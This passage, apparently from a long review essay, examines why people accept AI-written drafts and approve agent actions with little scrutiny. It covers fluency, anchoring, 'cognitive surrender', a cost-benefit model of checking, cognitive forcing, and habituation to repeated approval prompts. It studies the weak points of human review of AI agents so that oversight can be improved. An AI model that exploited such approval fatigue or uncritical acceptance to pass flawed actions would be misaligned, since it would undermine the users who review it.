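An attempt to remove one of the distortions also suggests that writers respond to quality. The researchers had the model generate several paragraphs and automatically picked the one predicted to best match how extreme the writer's own text seemed. This cut the exaggeration of political opinions by more than half, but writers' strict preference for the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs also did less to make writers seem clear, confident and knowledgeable, which is probably why fewer people wanted them. An assistant trained to produce drafts that users choose may therefore learn to overstate the users' views.

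However, the quality gap may be smaller outside the experiment. The participants were writing for a survey, on topics they had not chosen, and nobody was waiting for the result, so some of their paragraphs were probably worse than what they would write to a client.

People may also mistake smooth writing for correct writing, which would lead them to check a readable draft less carefully even when its content is no better. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a background in computer science edited research paper abstracts. Some received the original abstract of a published paper, and others received one that GPT-4o had written about the same research. Participants earned a bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their edited version.

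In a study by Hazra and colleagues, people who edited abstracts without being told where the text came from changed about 245 characters of an AI abstract and 310 of a human one. They rated the AI abstracts as more readable and were more confident in the result. After accounting for readability, the difference in confidence shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Their greater confidence in the AI abstracts did not correspond to a higher acceptance rate, since reviewers accepted 70.6% of the abstracts that began as AI text and 73.0% of those that began as human text, which is no measurable difference.

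This is evidence that readability raises confidence. The experiment did not count the errors that authors missed, so it does not show that readability also hides mistakes. But it could do so in the email to the client. The user asked for something smoother, and "We will try" reads more smoothly than "no", so the phrase that reverses the meaning may seem like the biggest improvement.

### The pull of the draft in view

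Anchoring is the tendency for a starting point to pull later judgments toward it. If it applies to writing, an edited text should stay close to the original draft, even when the writer tries to make it their own.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 81 people to produce texts where personal style matters most, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, received a language model's draft, and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. A separate program then measured how similar the texts were in style.

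Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to the language model's style, and to other participants' edited texts, than to what the same person wrote alone. The participants either did not notice this gap or did not mind it, since they rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone, and 3 to use the AI's draft unedited.

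The program may be measuring features of style that people don't care about. Baumler and colleagues also compared texts from different tasks, such as an apology with a set of vows, which could make people's edited drafts look less like their own writing than they were. So the participants were not necessarily wrong about their style. But the experiment does establish that a person's feeling that a text sounds like them is weak evidence that they would have written it that way.

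Anchoring explains why writers made only light edits to the AI's paragraph better than it explains why they chose it. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, writers composed their own paragraph first, so anchoring on the first version should have made them favor their own. But when they turned to the AI's paragraph, it became the starting point for any edits.

How much a draft appeals to people also depends on what they are trying to achieve. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran one trial in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial could use an AI assistant. The researchers promised some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality. Most participants with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft.

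Jo and Raghavan then traced how much of each final text came word for word from the assistant. For the camera pitches, the median was 87% when the bonus rewarded quality and 67% when it rewarded originality. Competition may account for some of this difference, because only the most original entries won the originality bonus, while anyone who passed a threshold won the quality bonus. Either way, many people in the quality group probably kept so much of the draft because they had no reason to change it, not simply because they were unable to.

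That may have been sensible, because texts written with the assistant scored higher on technical quality under both bonuses. However, a language model scored them, and it may give higher scores to the kind of prose that language models write.

### Saved effort and doubt about one's own skill

People may also choose an AI draft to avoid the work of writing. Consistent with this, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found that people most wanted help with emails that are hard to write. The researchers described 16 hypothetical work emails, in pairs, to 50 people who handle email professionally, and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI draft. Across the 16 emails, people's preferences had a correlation of 0.597 with the effort of writing and about zero with urgency.

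Yet participants ranked urgency as the most important factor. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but that overstates the difference, since the average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. Predictions based on participants' behaviour were also only modestly more accurate than those based on their stated reasons (61.3% against 57.7%). Still, participants apparently rated urgency as more important than their choices showed.

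In 52.1% of cases, the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study said the AI's version reflected their opinion better. They picked this reason from a list, and it is more flattering than "it sounded cleverer than mine". They may have believed it even if they chose the AI's version for another reason.

Saved effort cannot explain why the writers in that experiment chose the AI draft, because they had already finished their own paragraphs. It could explain why they edited the draft so little. Editing means reading closely, finding what is wrong and thinking of something better, whereas accepting the draft takes no work. For most real emails, accepting an AI draft saves the effort of both writing and editing, since a user who asks an assistant for a reply usually has not written one.

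Doubt about one's own skill is a harder explanation to test. If it is right, people who think they write badly should favour the AI's text even when their own is just as good. Some of the evidence supports this. In Hazra and colleagues' experiment, people with doctorates edited the unlabelled AI abstracts more than the human ones, while people with less education edited the human ones more. But education is not the same as confidence, and people with doctorates may just be better at spotting faults in an abstract.

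Weaker writers also have more to gain from AI. Röttger and colleagues found that AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident, and by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. Some of that gap is probably chance, because when a few readers happen to rate a paragraph very low, the next one tends to score higher, whoever writes it. Still, a person who doubts their writing and prefers the AI's may be judging both correctly. To isolate the effect of doubt, researchers would have to change people's confidence without changing their skill, for example by giving them random feedback on an earlier text.

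Familiarity with AI may also matter. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, the people who kept the most AI text reported more experience with AI. A reviewer who has used assistants for years is therefore not necessarily more critical of an agent's draft.

### Ownership and effort already spent

The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had just spent time on a paragraph about their own politics, yet they chose it outright over the alternative in fewer than one case in six. Two tendencies should have made them favor their own work. People tend to value objects more when they have put work into making them, which psychologists call the IKEA effect, and they tend to feel that their own words are theirs to defend.

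Perhaps owning their paragraphs did not keep the writers from choosing the AI's because people can feel that they own the AI's text too. The writers had supplied the opinion and were allowed to change every word. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, even participants who kept most of the assistant's text said that they were in charge and had used it as a base, which they adapted to their taste. If a few changes are enough to produce that feeling, a user who fixes the greeting of an email may feel responsible for the whole email without having checked the rest.

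People can accept AI text without feeling that it is theirs. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two opposing articles, highlighted whatever seemed important, and wrote an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. The AI based its suggestions only on the person's highlighted passages for one group, and on the full articles for the other.

The group with personalised suggestions highlighted more and read for longer, but then edited less and reported less ownership, autonomy and credit for the essay. Qin and colleagues think that people had begun highlighting to give the AI input rather than to understand the articles. In the other group, people who put more effort into reading also tended to edit more and feel more ownership. The study is small, and this last pattern is a correlation that may arise because people who care about an essay both read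 and edit more. Still, the study suggests that ownership makes people more careful only if their effort goes into the content itself. By that reasoning, a user who spends ten minutes perfecting an instruction to an assistant has not put that effort into checking the email.

### Why readers mark down text with an AI label

Readers, by contrast, seem to prefer writing they believe is human. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated poems and stories. The researchers varied only whether participants believed a human or an AI had written the text. Participants consistently gave lower ratings when they believed it was AI, by an average of 6.2% according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

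In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes how the researchers tried different genres and characters, praised the AI's abilities, and gave it a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty for AI writing. Readers were just as harsh when they believed a person had written the story with AI as a tool. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that readers found the text less authentic.

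The effect is modest and has not always appeared. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), the first version of the same researchers' project, reported no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. Labels may also change what people say more than what they do. Abel showed 654 people a story labelled as either human or AI writing. They rated it lower with the AI label, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. Participants in Hazra and colleagues' study did not edit abstracts more when they were labelled as AI-written. If anything they edited slightly less, and labelling the abstract as human-written clearly reduced their editing.

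These results are consistent with the preference for AI drafts. Raj and colleagues changed only the label on the text, so their results concern the label alone. Röttger and colleagues' writers compared two different texts and knew which one the AI had produced. They could have disliked the source and still chosen the AI's version because it was clearer.

Writers also judge authenticity differently from readers. Someone reading a stranger's poem wants to know whether anyone felt what it describes, and takes an AI label as a sign that nobody did. A writer who gives an AI their own opinion already knows that somebody holds it, so they can regard the AI's paragraph as an authentic statement of their view, even if they would think less of a stranger who did the same.

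People who email an agent's draft usually expect it to arrive without a label saying that an agent wrote it. The sender benefits from the clearer writing, and the recipient has no obvious reason to judge the message more harshly. If the recipient later learns or suspects that an agent wrote it, the sender may lose some of that benefit. Writers who expect this have a sound reason to prefer their own draft even when it is clumsier, particularly for an apology or a letter of condolence.

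### When the preference is a bias

Choosing an agent's draft over one's own shows automation bias only if the user neglects contrary evidence, which for an email is mainly their own knowledge of what they meant. Three users might each accept a rewrite that makes their refusal sound less firm. The first notices the change but accepts it because the email is now much clearer, which may be a good trade-off. The second misses the change because they never compare the rewrite with the original. The third notices it but assumes that the assistant must know best. Only the second and third users show automation bias, but all three make the same choice, so we cannot tell from a preference rate of 63% how common each kind of user is.

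An experiment could separate the effect of a draft's source from the effect of its text by swapping the labels on two drafts of equal quality. Researchers would use a user's notes for an email to prepare two drafts, A and B, which blind readers judge to be equally clear and equally faithful to the notes. They would tell half the users that the assistant wrote A and a human colleague wrote B, and tell the other half the reverse. Suppose users choose A 60% of the time when it is labelled as the assistant's and 40% of the time when it is labelled as the colleague's. The text of A is the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference comes from the label, and users are favouring the assistant as a source. If they choose A equally often under both labels, the label has no effect.

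Testing whether people prefer an agent's draft to their own is harder, because they recognise what they wrote. Researchers could prepare two light revisions of the user's own email, equal in quality. They could present one as the user's draft with its spelling corrected and the other as the assistant's rewrite, and swap those descriptions between users. They would have to explain the deception afterwards. The revisions would also need to be light enough for users to believe either description, so the experiment could provide little evidence about complete rewrites.

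Swapping labels would miss people who accept any smooth text, whoever wrote it. They would show no label effect but would still approve a polished email that says the wrong thing. To detect this, researchers could make the same change of meaning in a polished draft and a plain one, such as replacing "no" with "we will try". If users missed the change more often in the polished draft, fluency would be making errors harder to notice. The share of altered drafts that users accepted would also directly measure over-reliance, which preference rates do not.

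### From opinion paragraphs to emails and actions

Röttger and colleagues' results probably apply best to messages where the user's tone and position matter, such as the refusal to the client. The researchers acknowledge that people may read more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake. The three models in the main study date from 2025, and newer ones may distort in other ways, although all three shifted readers' impressions in largely the same directions.

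Reviewing an email could be easier or harder than reviewing an opinion paragraph. It could be easier because emails often contain facts, such as a date or a price, and people seem fairly willing to correct those. Baumler and colleagues' participants reported correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts they edited. A wrong date is also easier to identify as an error than a slightly overstated opinion. But reviewing an email could be harder because the user often has only a rough idea of what they want to say, and may let the assistant's draft decide it. Röttger and colleagues' writers had just written out their own view, so they could compare the AI's paragraph with it.

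This matters for agents that show a message before sending it. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' experiment strongly, and reasonably, wanted to approve an email first. But if people change fewer than a quarter of the paragraphs that state their own politics, showing them the email will not by itself ensure that it says what they mean. Users will stop emails they did not want to send at all, but they may be much less likely to correct ones that are slightly off.

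The experiments on writing offer less guidance about other actions. A user who approves the deletion of 140 old files has no list of their own to compare with the assistant's, and a list of file names has little style to judge, so a preference for better writing cannot explain why someone approves the deletion without opening the folder. Fluency could still matter when the assistant explains its plan in confident prose, and anchoring could matter when the user starts from the assistant's itinerary and adjusts it.

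## How the effort of checking and correcting shapes acceptance

A user who approves the deletion of 140 old files without opening the folder may have decided that looking inside isn't worth the time. Sometimes that decision is right, because a check is worth making only if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the effort it takes.

### When a check is worth making

Checking pays when

q × d × L > c

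where q is the chance that the action contains a harmful error, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if nobody finds it, and c is the cost of the check, which is mostly the reviewer's time.

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 destroys something the user needs, the loss is $2,000, and looking through the folder first would reveal the problem half the time. Each check then saves 1/1,000 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $1, on average. For a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, the check is worth making only if it takes less than two minutes.

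L includes only the loss that the check prevents. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a month and the user would notice within that time that the contract was gone, L may be no more than the trouble of restoring it. Checking can also lead people to refuse sound actions. If users who open the folder wrongly refuse 5% of sound deletions, and each refusal wastes $5, this adds about 25 cents to the average cost of a check.

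A user who always skips the five-minute check will probably lose a file eventually. This looks careless in hindsight, but the time spent on all those checks would have been worth more than the file. The inequality also suggests an answer to the earlier question of when evidence is "available" to a reviewer: when looking for it is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose there is a one-in-20 chance that page four of the hotel's terms contains an $80 cancellation fee, and reading the page would reveal it 90% of the time. Reading the page is then worth $3.60. A user who skips it is making a mistake if reading takes five minutes, worth $2.50, but not if it takes half an hour, worth $15.

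Bias begins when people misjudge the chance that an action is harmful (q), the chance that a check catches the harm (d) or the loss if it goes through (L). A user who thinks that only one deletion in 10,000 is harmful will value the check at 10 cents instead of $1. Someone who wrongly believes there is a backup will set L too low. Overestimating d can make people feel safer than they are. If a glance at the list of file names catches only one in 100 harmful errors, it is worth 2 cents, but a user who believes it catches half of them will approve the list with confidence. People can also check too much, such as by spending ten minutes on something that could hardly go wrong.

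Sometimes a reviewer judges all three correctly but does not bear the loss. An employee who approves an agent's payments spends their own time checking them, but the company loses the money if one is wrong. Skipping the check may then suit the employee and harm the company, and training in probability would not change that.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Many people accept an AI's answer even when they could work out the right one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They studied it in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

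Participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot next to each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

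| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If those effects held, the chatbot would help people on balance whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong about half the time and still slightly improved the average score.

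Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles, and when they did and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people were already tempted to give. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, including those on which participants didn't consult it. If it had no effect on those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) on the puzzles where they did. As a rough estimate, then, out of every 80 times that people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been right without the chatbot about 27 times. In most of the other cases they would have been wrong anyway.

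Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers, from 65% to 77%. Some of that increase was justified, since they got slightly more puzzles right. But people with the chatbot overestimated their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. Their confidence did not measurably fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for participants with unlimited time, and the two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often. The deadline mainly made people worse at finding the right answer. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, only 6.2% of those under time pressure rejected its answer and found the right one, about 12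 percentage points fewer than without a deadline. More of them rejected its answer and still got the puzzle wrong. Time pressure seems to have lowered d in the inequality more than it raised acceptance.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% against 12.4%. They were therefore better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the other group.

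However, rewards and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, and someone who has solved a puzzle can easily reject a wrong answer to it. Wrong chatbot answers still reduced accuracy at least as much in the rewarded group as in the unrewarded group. Compared with working without AI, they lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the rewarded group and about 12 points in the unrewarded group, but the difference may be chance because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI.

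### Whether the results need a "System 3"

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain that can supply input to either of the others or replace both. They distinguish surrender from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over a limited task, such as multiplying two numbers, but keeps control of the problem. They also consider surrender broader than automation bias, because it is a general disposition to depend on AI for judgments rather than a particular kind of error.

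*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on mathematics problems, gives a good reason to keep distinguishing between handing over a step and handing over the reasoning. It found that students who used generative AI retained less knowledge, and it contrasts this with calculators and spreadsheets, which saved time without the same decline. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem. But a person can also hand over the reasoning to a classmate, so this doesn't show that AI is a new system of thought.

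The experiments fit the older idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its expected benefit. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were less swayed by the chatbot, presumably because they found checking less of a burden. Those who scored higher on an intelligence test also resisted wrong answers better, which makes sense if their checks were more likely to find the error. People who trusted AI more followed it more, presumably because they thought errors were rarer.

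Shaw and Nave argue that the third experiment helps to rule out the explanation that people follow AI only because they believe it is accurate. If that were the only reason, feedback that exposes the AI's errors should weaken the habit. The feedback did weaken it, but people still followed more than half of the wrong answers, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence of surrender. However, someone who can't solve a puzzle has no better answer than the chatbot's. A person who followed it every time would have got about half the puzzles right, slightly more than the 45.8% that people got right alone in the first experiment. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

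Surrender is also hard to test because they classify people by their answers, while the theory is about how people think. They count a person as having surrendered if the chatbot was wrong and the person gave the same answer, and as having offloaded if the person rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. So someone who thinks hard but reaches the same wrong answer by falling for the puzzle's trap has surrendered, and someone who reads the chatbot's answer, ignores it completely and solves the puzzle has offloaded.

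Psychologists disagree about the first two systems. Sherman and Klein (2023) criticise a prominent version of the two-system theory for adjustments that make it less simple and harder to disprove. They argue that researchers must test which features a mental process has instead of assuming that the features occur together in two fixed sets. A theory that adds a third system would need to predict something that explanations based on effort and advice-taking don't. One test, which Shaw and Nave's experiments did not include, would be to have a human tutor give the same answers and explanations as the AI. If people followed the tutor just as often and became just as confident, there would be little reason to treat AI as a separate system.

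### When refusing takes more work than accepting

Dealing with an error can take a reviewer more effort than finding it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this effort in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, basing the incorrect ones on mistakes that language models make. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct one. The researchers separately varied whether the first three values were all correct or all incorrect,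 and whether participants could win a bonus. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had incorrect values.

People who had to type a correction marked fewer values as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong ones. The published summary emphasises this result, but the same people also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), and the groups did not differ after Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The typing requirement therefore seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a value (their response criterion) without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

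There are two possible reasons why participants made fewer corrections. Some may have shirked, suspecting an error but accepting the value anyway to avoid typing. Others may have done a useful check by looking for the correct value, finding nothing better, and realising that the AI had been right.

How much the effort of typing a correction matters depends on what the user would lose by accepting the error. Typing a few words is trivial for a user who could lose a $2,000 contract. Participants in an online study lose nothing by accepting a wrong value, so a few seconds of typing may be enough to change their answer. Similarly, an assistant that asks "What should I do instead?" whenever a user refuses a plan may lead users to accept plans with small flaws, such as a hotel slightly too far from the station.

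Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including age and sex. They had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, without saying the two studies were connected. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct values.

This seems to conflict with the experiment Lee and See described, in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more failures. But most of the scored values in Beck and colleagues' study were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything without reading it would have been right on four of the seven tables. Suspicion would not help in the same way with an agent that is right 95% of the time. An employer who chose sceptics as reviewers on this evidence might mainly get more needless refusals.

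Detection depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of values with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions on the screen. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. When people don't know what an error looks like, d is low however long they spend on the check.

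### Why rewards worked in one experiment and not in the other

The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no meaningful effect, but in Shaw and Nave's experiment, rewards and feedback more than doubled the rejection of wrong answers. The rewards differed greatly in strength. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, an average of 7.5p per person, or less than a penny per table. People spent nearly a minute on each table, and checking one more carefully would hardly have changed their chance of finishing in the top 10%. Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents for every right answer, regardless of how other participants performed.

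Feedback may matter more than money. Participants who copy an answer from the chatbot and then learn that it was wrong have a reason to raise their estimate of q. Beck and colleagues don't describe any such feedback, so their participants probably learned that the first three values were wrong only if they noticed it themselves. This could explain why early errors didn't make people more careful later. Shaw and Nave always combined the money with the feedback, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

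Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money by itself. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

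A monetary reward for each answer can modestly reduce people's reliance on bad advice, even without feedback. In the first experiment that offered money, participants asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and the share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. In the later experiments, which reminded people of the stakes before each question, that share rose from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. Shaw and Nave's larger effect probably comes partly from the feedback and partly from the task, since people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, which doesn't help with a uniform they don't remember.

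These results are also clearer evidence of misjudgment than Shaw and Nave's. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first of these experiments, participants with AI were right far less often than that, yet they declined to answer only 2% of the time, versus 21% for people without AI. Without stakes, having AI raised participants' average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

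It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. They couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually sensible in ordinary life. Some newer models also answered most of the same questions correctly. The participants may have applied an estimate of q that was fair elsewhere to questions it didn't fit. A user could make the same mistake by trusting an agent on an obscure visa rule because it has always been right about flights.

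### Making people think before they accept

If people accept too readily because accepting is easy, a designer can make it harder. Cognitive forcing does this by making people think before they accept, for example by requiring them to give a reason or an answer of their own. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced the approach to research on AI advice, although researchers had earlier tried similar ways of slowing down medical diagnosis. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) summarises the 2021 work as finding that people adopted AI suggestions more critically when the suggestions appeared after a delay or only on request.

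A delay works partly by reducing the extra time that checking takes. If the assistant makes a user wait 20 seconds before approving a deletion, the user can spend those seconds looking through the folder. A two-minute check then takes only 100 seconds longer than not checking. Some users will spend the wait on something else, so a delay doesn't ensure that they check.

Tao and colleagues tested a more demanding measure, requiring a written reason, with students in a university data science course. The students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, a language model, then suggested eight revisions to each proposal. The researchers had instructed it to make four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, and the other three recommended an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of results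 and an unsuitable structure.

The main comparison involved 129 students. About half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the rest also had to write a brief reason for each decision, whichever way they decided. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only clicked. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be chance. Their d′, calculated from these averages, was about 1.3, compared with 0.5. The requirement therefore improved discernment, which the general warnings about AI writing had failed to do. (All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.)

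Many of the reasons were shallow. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about their benefits. Some pasted "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. Students also rejected bad suggestions for poor reasons. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem, while 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Those 18 might have rejected a real theory on the same grounds.

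It is puzzling that such thin reasons went with much better decisions. Writing even three words may make a person reread the suggestion, and rereading may have improved the decisions. The extra time may also have helped by itself. Being asked for reasons may have hinted that some suggestions were bad, although if students had simply become more suspicious, they should have rejected more of the sound ones too. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Adding a group that had to write something irrelevant for the same length of time would help separate them.

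Among students who did not simply accept everything, the requirement also raised the median time for the eight decisions from about two minutes to about five, or by 22 seconds per suggestion. Since half the suggestions were flawed, each student avoided about one flawed suggestion for three minutes of extra work, which seems worthwhile. If only one suggestion in 100 were flawed and the effect stayed the same, people would spend about two and a half hours writing reasons per flawed suggestion avoided. That would be too long to spend preventing an awkward sentence, but it would be justified if it kept a contract from being deleted.

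Written reasons also help only people who know enough to find a fault. Several students spotted the invented theory because they already knew the literature on learning. Tao and colleagues worry that the requirement could therefore widen the gap between well-prepared students and others, but they could not test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of prior knowledge. They also did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

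### Which choice is cheap

Commercial writing assistants often list suggestions with an option to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the suggestions takes a judgment and a click for each. Tao and colleagues reproduced this setup with a third group of 62 students, 32% of whom accepted everything. Requiring a separate click for each suggestion barely changed that figure, so the number of clicks was not the main obstacle to choosing among them.

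| Design | Work to accept | Work to refuse | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question for the whole list (Tao and colleagues) | One click for everything | Reading and choosing among suggestions | 32% accepted everything |
| A decision on each suggestion (Tao and colleagues) | A click | A click | 31% accepted everything |
| A reason for each decision (Tao and colleagues) | A written reason | A written reason | 16% accepted everything |
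| A typed correction (Beck and colleagues) | A click | A click and the correct value | Fewer refusals of wrong and right values alike |

Requiring a separate decision makes accepting and refusing take the same number of clicks, but accepting without thinking still takes less effort than thinking. Requiring written reasons narrows that gap, because a student who has to write something either way saves less effort by not reading. Requiring typed corrections widens it, because they add work only for people who refuse. The two experiments used different tasks and different people, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the idea that adding work to one choice pushes people toward the other, while adding work to both can improve their judgment.

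By the same reasoning, adding work only to acceptance should make people refuse more actions, both good and bad. If the user had to type each file's name before the assistant deleted it, they would probably keep the contract, but also most of the other 139 files. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge the values and another correct the ones the first group flags. An agent can divide the work similarly with a single user. The user could reject the trip plan with one click and leave the agent to work out an alternative, so that rejecting the plan takes no more effort than accepting it. But the user would still have to review the new plan, and a user who expects many revisions may decide that the first plan is good enough.

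## What repeated approval requests do to attention

In the experiments on checking, each person made roughly six to ten decisions. A coding agent that asks for approval before every command can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, nearly all of them about harmless commands. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as approval prompts repeat.

Three different processes could make reviewers miss harmful commands when they face repeated approval requests. Vigilance declines when people watch for something over a long period. Habituation makes people respond less to a dialogue they have seen many times. People also tend to miss targets that rarely appear, even when they have only just started looking. A rest might restore vigilance and a redesigned dialogue might reduce habituation, but harmful commands would still be rare, so reviewers could still miss them.

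### Watching for a long time

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began laboratory research on vigilance in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked him to study lapses of attention among people on watch. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for up to two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

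Since the early 1960s, researchers have asked whether people on watch become less able to tell a signal from its background (a lower d′) or less willing to report one (a higher response criterion). Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of vigilance research in *The vigilance decrement* and describe explanations of both kinds, including some that combine the two.

An approval prompt differs from the Clock Test because it stops the agent and waits for an answer, so the user can't miss the prompt itself. The test is more like letting an agent run without prompts and trying to notice when to step in, since no signal marks that moment or the test's double step.

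### Seeing the same dialogue again

Habituation to warnings can develop even when people see only a few a day. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students install and rank apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions that the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on the list, and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps. (The researchers secretly ran the store, so the apps were safe.)

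At the start of a three-week study, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% among those whose warning always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warning kept changing in appearance.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so exhaustion is an unlikely explanation. Rarity is also an unlikely explanation, since more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. Nothing bad happened to either group after they installed a risky app. That may have made students relax, but it can't explain why the unchanging warning did worse. The analysis covered only risky apps, however, so the changing warnings may have made students refuse more apps of every kind without making them any better at telling risky apps from safe ones.

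Habituation also begins quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains to measure their responses to warnings, and found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after only the second exposure. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a dialogue repeatedly in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% recognised the change immediately.

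People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues found that people who had grown used to a frequent non-security notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and followed it less often. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers attribute it to this similarity rather than to fatigue. If an assistant uses the same dialog box to ask about opening a calendar and deleting 140 files, users may therefore pay less attention to the deletion request, even the first time they see it.

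### Looking for something rare

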